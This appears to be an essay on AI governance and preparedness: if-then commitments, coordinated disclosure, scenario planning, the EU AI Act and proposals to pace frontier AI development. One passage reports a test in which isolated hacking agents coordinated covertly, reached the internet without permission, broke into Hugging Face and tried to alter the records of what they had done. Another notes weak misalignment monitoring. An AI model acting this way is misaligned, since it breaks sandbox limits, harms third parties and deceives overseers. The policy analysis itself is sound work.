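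Wildavsky also objected to the expense of defending against specific dangers. He argued that people can imagine far more dangers than will occur, and that a defence against one is often useless against the others, whereas wealth, knowledge and capable organisations help against almost any danger. He accepted that anticipation works better when people can predict a danger accurately and know how to prevent it, but he thought such cases were rare.

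Learning from error works only if people survive the error and can undo it. After a release of mirror bacteria, people might be able to do neither, and Barnett's analysis of AI rests on the worry that governments will recognise a point of no return only after passing it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that laws, institutions and physical defences can take years to set up, so a government that starts when a danger arrives will finish too late. They want governments to prepare these measures in advance and activate them as evidence emerges.

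Collingridge distrusted prediction as much as Wildavsky did, but drew a different lesson. He wanted decision-makers to prefer reversible decisions, keep other options open, and choose courses where a mistake does little harm. A company that offers access to a model only through its own computers is following this advice, whether or not it knows of any danger.

Resilience in Wildavsky's sense also needs some preparation. A country can cope with a surprise only if it already has laboratories, stocks and trained people, which somebody has to pay for in advance. Governments have to choose how specific their preparations should be.

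### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that companies and governments agree on their responses before anyone knows when they will need them. For example, a developer could commit that if its model can guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer will ensure that customers cannot easily get such help from it, and will delay the model if that protection is not ready. People can make the same commitment even if they disagree about whether models will gain this ability in two years or in twenty.

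Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. Anthropic had published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish their own.

A company has to set its trigger well below the dangerous level, because it tests only now and then and needs time to install protections. If the ability grows at a steady rate,

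trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^((time between tests + time to install protections) / doubling time).

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. The company tests every three months and needs five months to install protections. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every eight months. At that rate, the company would need to start installing protections when a test shows that a model can complete 20-hour tasks. With AISI's February estimate of 4.7 months, that trigger would fall to about 12 hours. A company that kept the 20-hour trigger could be more than three months late.

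Some triggers have worked. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give novices serious help with such weapons, so it launched the model with the stronger safeguards it had promised for that case. OpenAI also delayed Astra in August 2026 because of a danger level it had defined beforehand. Unlike DuPont, these companies had at least described in advance the evidence that would make them act.

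A company can still judge its own evidence and rewrite its own promise. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) observes that developers' thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders have no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. It also reports that since February 2026 Anthropic's policy has made any slowdown depend on rivals taking verifiable measures. This condition is understandable, since a company that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one, but it makes the promise least likely to hold in a close race, when people need it most.

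In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic judged that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

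If a model is considered safe only because its abilities are limited, that reassurance stops holding as models improve. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). An outside reviewer can therefore correct a company's account of itself, but METR cannot make the company act on the correction.

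### Telling the defenders first

Security researchers who find a software flaw have long told the software's maker privately and allowed time for a fix before publishing. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar routine for dangerous abilities in AI models. A "finder" who discovers such an ability reports it to a "coordinator", a clearinghouse that sorts the reports. The coordinator passes the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them. The aim is to give defenders as much time as possible before the public, and therefore attackers, learn of the ability.

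Defenders need a useful way to act on the warning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments could strengthen vulnerable systems, AI companies could develop countermeasures, and firms that rent out computers could tighten security. In one of their examples, a developer finds before launch that its model is good at attacking computers, and the developer and the government use that ability to protect critical infrastructure. Anthropic attempted something very similar with Project Glasswing two years later, except that it filled two of the three roles itself.

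| Role | Proposal of 2024 | Mythos Preview, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | Developers and outside researchers | Anthropic |
| Coordinator | An office in the US government, chosen by Congress | Anthropic |
| Defenders | Working groups of agencies with named leaders, and private companies | About 50 organisations that Anthropic chose |

Congress had not appointed a coordinator. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models, although O'Brien and colleagues found problems with how the government could use the reports. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In late April 2026, CISA, which helps defend the country against cyberattacks, still had no access to Mythos Preview.

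O'Brien and colleagues had also warned that vague definitions could produce too many reports as well as too few. Companies that fear punishment for silence will report everything, while those unsure of their legal protection may report nothing. In 2026, however, there were too many reports because the model itself found flaws faster than volunteers could fix them.

Since June, when Amazon's findings about Fable 5 led to export controls, the greater danger may be too few reports. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) point out in *The Next Mythos Moments* that executives who discover a dangerous biological ability in their next model may now hesitate to tell the government. Nobody has shown that a company has kept quiet for this reason. But a voluntary system relies on people who find a danger expecting a measured response, and a duty to report would reduce that reliance. California introduced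 such a duty for serious incidents in January 2026, and New York's begins in January 2027.

The proposal also assumes that somebody notices the ability in time. A developer has no head start to share if it learns of an ability only when its AI agents use it, as in a test that Chan and colleagues describe. OpenAI set about 1,200 agents to work on hacking tasks, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done.

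### Planning for abilities rather than predictions

Influenza was the leading threat on Britain's register of national risks from 2008 to 2020, according to Mengesha and colleagues. The government wrote a pandemic strategy in 2011, stockpiled flu drugs and held exercises. The drugs did not work against COVID-19, which people without symptoms could spread, and the strategy focused on coping with a pandemic rather than stopping its spread. In July 2024 the public inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had correctly predicted the general danger, a pandemic, but their plan failed because it was too specific to influenza.

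Less specific preparation worked better. Scientists at Oxford had already used a harmless carrier virus to make an experimental vaccine against MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus. In early 2020 they adapted the same carrier to Covid-19, and the result became one of the main vaccines. The method could be used against several diseases, so they did not need to know in advance which would come next.

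Mengesha and colleagues want governments to plan for AI in a similar way. Officials usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top of the list. Britain's main risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any risk estimated to occur less than once in 100,000 years. A novel danger from AI can easily be left out just because nobody can estimate its likelihood well.

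One proposed approach starts with a varied set of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. Each class has three yes-or-no features, which can be combined in up to eight ways. For cyberattacks, the features are whether somebody intends the harm, whether only a few actors have the ability, and whether the AI acts without human approval. Working through the combinations forces planners to include awkward ones they might otherwise overlook. In a US government list from the 2000s, 12 of the 15 planning scenarios were about terrorism, which skewed the abilities that officials then prepared.

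The planners then pair each scenario with abilities a government might need, such as containing a model or mobilising institutions. For each pair, they ask whether the ability would help, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They also rate its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. A government can search the resulting table by whatever rule it prefers. A cautious one might choose abilities that help in many scenarios and do little harm, while another might prepare only for the worst cases.

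In a pilot, the researchers rated 13 of the 65 abilities themselves, each no more than twice, and they regard the results as illustrative. They judged that governments could improvise only one of the 13 in time. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries helped in the most scenarios. But mobilising institutions was rated able to change the outcome of a crisis in only 4 per cent of scenarios, compared with 32 per cent for restricting a model's deployment. A government that develops only broadly useful abilities could therefore be well coordinated but unable to change the outcome.

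Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities at once. If a government had a 90 per cent chance of having each ability ready, and these chances were independent, it would have only a 28 per cent chance of having all 12. In practice the chances are not independent, since the same agency may supply several abilities, but a plan can still fail completely if one is missing.

Thirteen abilities are too few to base a budget on, and a different team might choose other scenarios. A full table would need several experts to judge each of 1,820 pairs. The method also measures only what governments need, so somebody must check separately what each country has. Two of its suggestions are still cheap enough to adopt on weak evidence: governments could name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and find out now whether officials have working relationships with the companies they would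 have to call.

The method does not specify when governments should act on what they have prepared. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests observable triggers for reconsidering a plan, such as an AI system completing software projects that last several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. Language models drafted most of the report under human direction.

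Because forecasts change so much, it helps to agree in advance to reconsider a plan when a particular ability appears, rather than on a fixed date. In surveys a year apart, researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. An office could have kept a plan of this kind through that change, but would have had to redo a timetable based on the earlier survey.

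### The AI Act and the value of a bill in progress

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal's rules depended mainly on what a system was for, such as screening job applicants, and it had no rules for general-purpose models, which have no single purpose. Governments had begun to discuss this gap before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament voted for duties on the makers of such models in June 2023. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary codes instead. Negotiators agreed on binding rules that December, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026.

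Getting from the proposal to enforcement took a little over five years. If the Commission had started only when ChatGPT appeared and had taken equally long, enforcement would have begun in about March 2028, so having an existing bill saved roughly 19 months. The true saving could be smaller, because a shorter law on general-purpose models alone might have passed faster.

The bill was useful even though its drafters had not foreseen the technology that became its most urgent subject. They had already assembled officials, definitions and a legislative timetable, so others could add the missing rules. But *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Brussels think tank CFG, warns that the Act may be premature and could lock institutions into rules that do not fit how AI develops. It also predicts that the Act will be difficult to amend.

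Some parts of the EU's AI Act are easier to correct than others. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The Commission can change that figure without a new law, which fits Collingridge's case for keeping decisions correctable, because better training methods can quickly make any fixed figure obsolete. Changing whom the Act covers or what it lets officials do would require new legislation.

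A standing power also has to fit the danger. In June 2026 the American government could act within days, but only by using a law written for exports. The European law has more suitable powers, but it came into force too slowly for them to be used that month. Mengesha and colleagues add that laws requiring companies to report incidents are written on the assumption that the government can contain those incidents. The official who receives a report needs staff who understand it and somewhere to send those staff.

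### Vaccines take longer than software fixes

Leicht and Phillips-Robins, who work on AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, think Mythos Preview was in some ways an easy case, because a few weeks' lead might have been enough for software makers. A biological danger would require vaccines, stocks of protective equipment and ways to detect new pathogens, which the government could not create in the weeks between a worrying test and a model's release.

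A few weeks was too short even for much of the software, given how slowly volunteers fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found. But AI can still speed up the writing of a fix more than it can speed up a vaccination campaign. Chan and colleagues note that a virus copies and spreads itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient. The COVID-19 vaccination effort was exceptionally fast, but eleven months still passed between scientists publishing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and Britain giving its first dose outside trials that December.

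The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues found that governments could handle biological and cyber scenarios with existing institutions more often than they could handle loss of control. This seems to contradict the argument above, but the pilot rated what officials could do in a crisis, such as coordinate a response. A health ministry that can coordinate a response may still have no masks to send.

Masks and monitoring equipment stockpiled for a biological attack would also help in a natural pandemic, so less of the money would be wasted if the attack never came. Many preparations against AI lack this advantage. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also recommend checking orders for synthetic DNA, which would make some attacks harder to carry out. Wildavsky's argument against specific defences has little force against measures that work for so many diseases.

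Leicht and Phillips-Robins also worry that unprepared governments will overreact. Officials without agreed tests, standards or partial measures can only tolerate a new model or ban it. After Mythos Preview appeared, one senior White House adviser suggested that the government approve AI models as it does drugs, with developers proving them safe before release. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect intelligence agencies to take over if civilian agencies cannot respond, and intelligence agencies tend to favour secrecy and central control.

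The events of June 2026 support this argument, though they are only one case, and the government reversed its decision within 18 days. Preparation also does not guarantee restraint. In 1976 the American government had the means to carry out mass vaccination, and it vaccinated 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Officials also need evidence about which response fits the danger, and permission to choose a smaller response.

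Open-weight models make that choice especially difficult because testers cannot rely on the models' safeguards. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want the Commerce Department's testing institute to develop separate tests for open models before an alarming one appears. Otherwise, they fear, officials will simply ban such models, at least on American servers.

### Slowing development to gain time

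Good preparation takes years, so some people want to slow AI until preparations catch up. In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, uses "pacing" in *How to pace the US frontier* to mean controlling when developers build AI above a stated level of ability. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wanted to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040.

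The employees' letter was about automated development because AI now does much of the work of building AI. If each model speeds up work on the next, progress could accelerate until new laws and defences become useless before anyone finishes them. Chan and colleagues use a number, *r*, to compare how fast the automated workforce grows with how fast good ideas become harder to find. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1 and slows when it is below 1.

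Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range once AI did all of the research, and nothing else slowed it, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months. At that speed, the ten months a legislature might take to pass a law would bring more than eight years of progress at today's pace. Limited computing power for experiments could prevent this, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence for that mixed.

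On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation to slow this process. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build later ones. Pacing the frontier would turn if-then commitments into law by letting the government block a model that reached a dangerous level of ability without better safety and security to match.

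Amodei rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. But Anthropic immediately adopted weaker versions of some of his proposals. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to improve its successors. It also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

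*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how much time such measures would gain. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applied the same model to the waiting periods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) made a rougher estimate for a rule that would let a company use at most 15 per cent of its computing power to make AI more capable.

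| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week postponement of one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
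| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for this research, from January 2027 | A rapid acceleration of AI progress | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The six-week postponement gains so little time because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period works better because it applies to every new model, although researchers can still use the previous one, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low and stresses that the estimates for the waiting periods are very uncertain. The two analyses agree, but this is weak confirmation because they share a model. The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei does, so it has no reason to exaggerate the benefits of his proposals.

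Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, since the postponement may hurt Anthropic considerably and still make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. The 18,000 repairs may be worth more than the two or three days, because they could prevent the theft of a model's weights, a release that nobody could reverse.

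Fourteen days is long enough to run existing tests but too short to develop new ones, since AISI spent five months building its hardest simulated network. The wait is also much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for the whole industry. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Amodei says Anthropic may extend the fourteen days.

OpenAI has suggested a different limit, based on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Better models generally have lower perplexity, so companies would agree not to go below a certain value until they could monitor AI well enough. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help but prefer other measures, partly because companies could cheat. For example, a company could build an extremely capable model that never used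 the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear less advanced than it was.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time people need. Amodei thinks that with the right choices companies can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. Lifland thinks a high degree of safety would take many years of slower progress, which would require an agreement with China. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Lifland is right, the United States could not safely get the time it needs by slowing down without China.

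### The charge of regulatory capture

Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks called them regulatory capture, meaning that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to restrain. In September he had made a simpler objection, that AI companies do not need the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports this objection approvingly.

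Anthropic's postponement proves him right about a single company, but a company that slows down alone for a year may only hand its lead to a rival that doesn't. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that the companies themselves admit none of them can bring about a coordinated slowdown on its own.

Anthropic has a financial interest in regulation. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that the company cannot afford to let more competitors into the market unless its revenue keeps accelerating. A large company could pay for audits and resident evaluators more easily than a small one, so a law that applied widely could protect the current leaders.

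Several of Amodei's proposals fit that motive badly. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with a federal law. A company trying to protect itself would normally ask to be shielded from both the state laws and the liability. The waiting period would also mainly delay whichever company had just built a much more capable model, which would often be Anthropic. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to examine the rule rather than to reject it. DuPont expected to profit from replacing CFCs, and the ban still protected the ozone layer.

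Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Without the companies designing it, officials would have to write the tests and judge the results themselves. Leicht and Phillips-Robins say most American agencies sorely lack the expertise to do this and want the Commerce Department's testing institute to hire more people before the next alarm.
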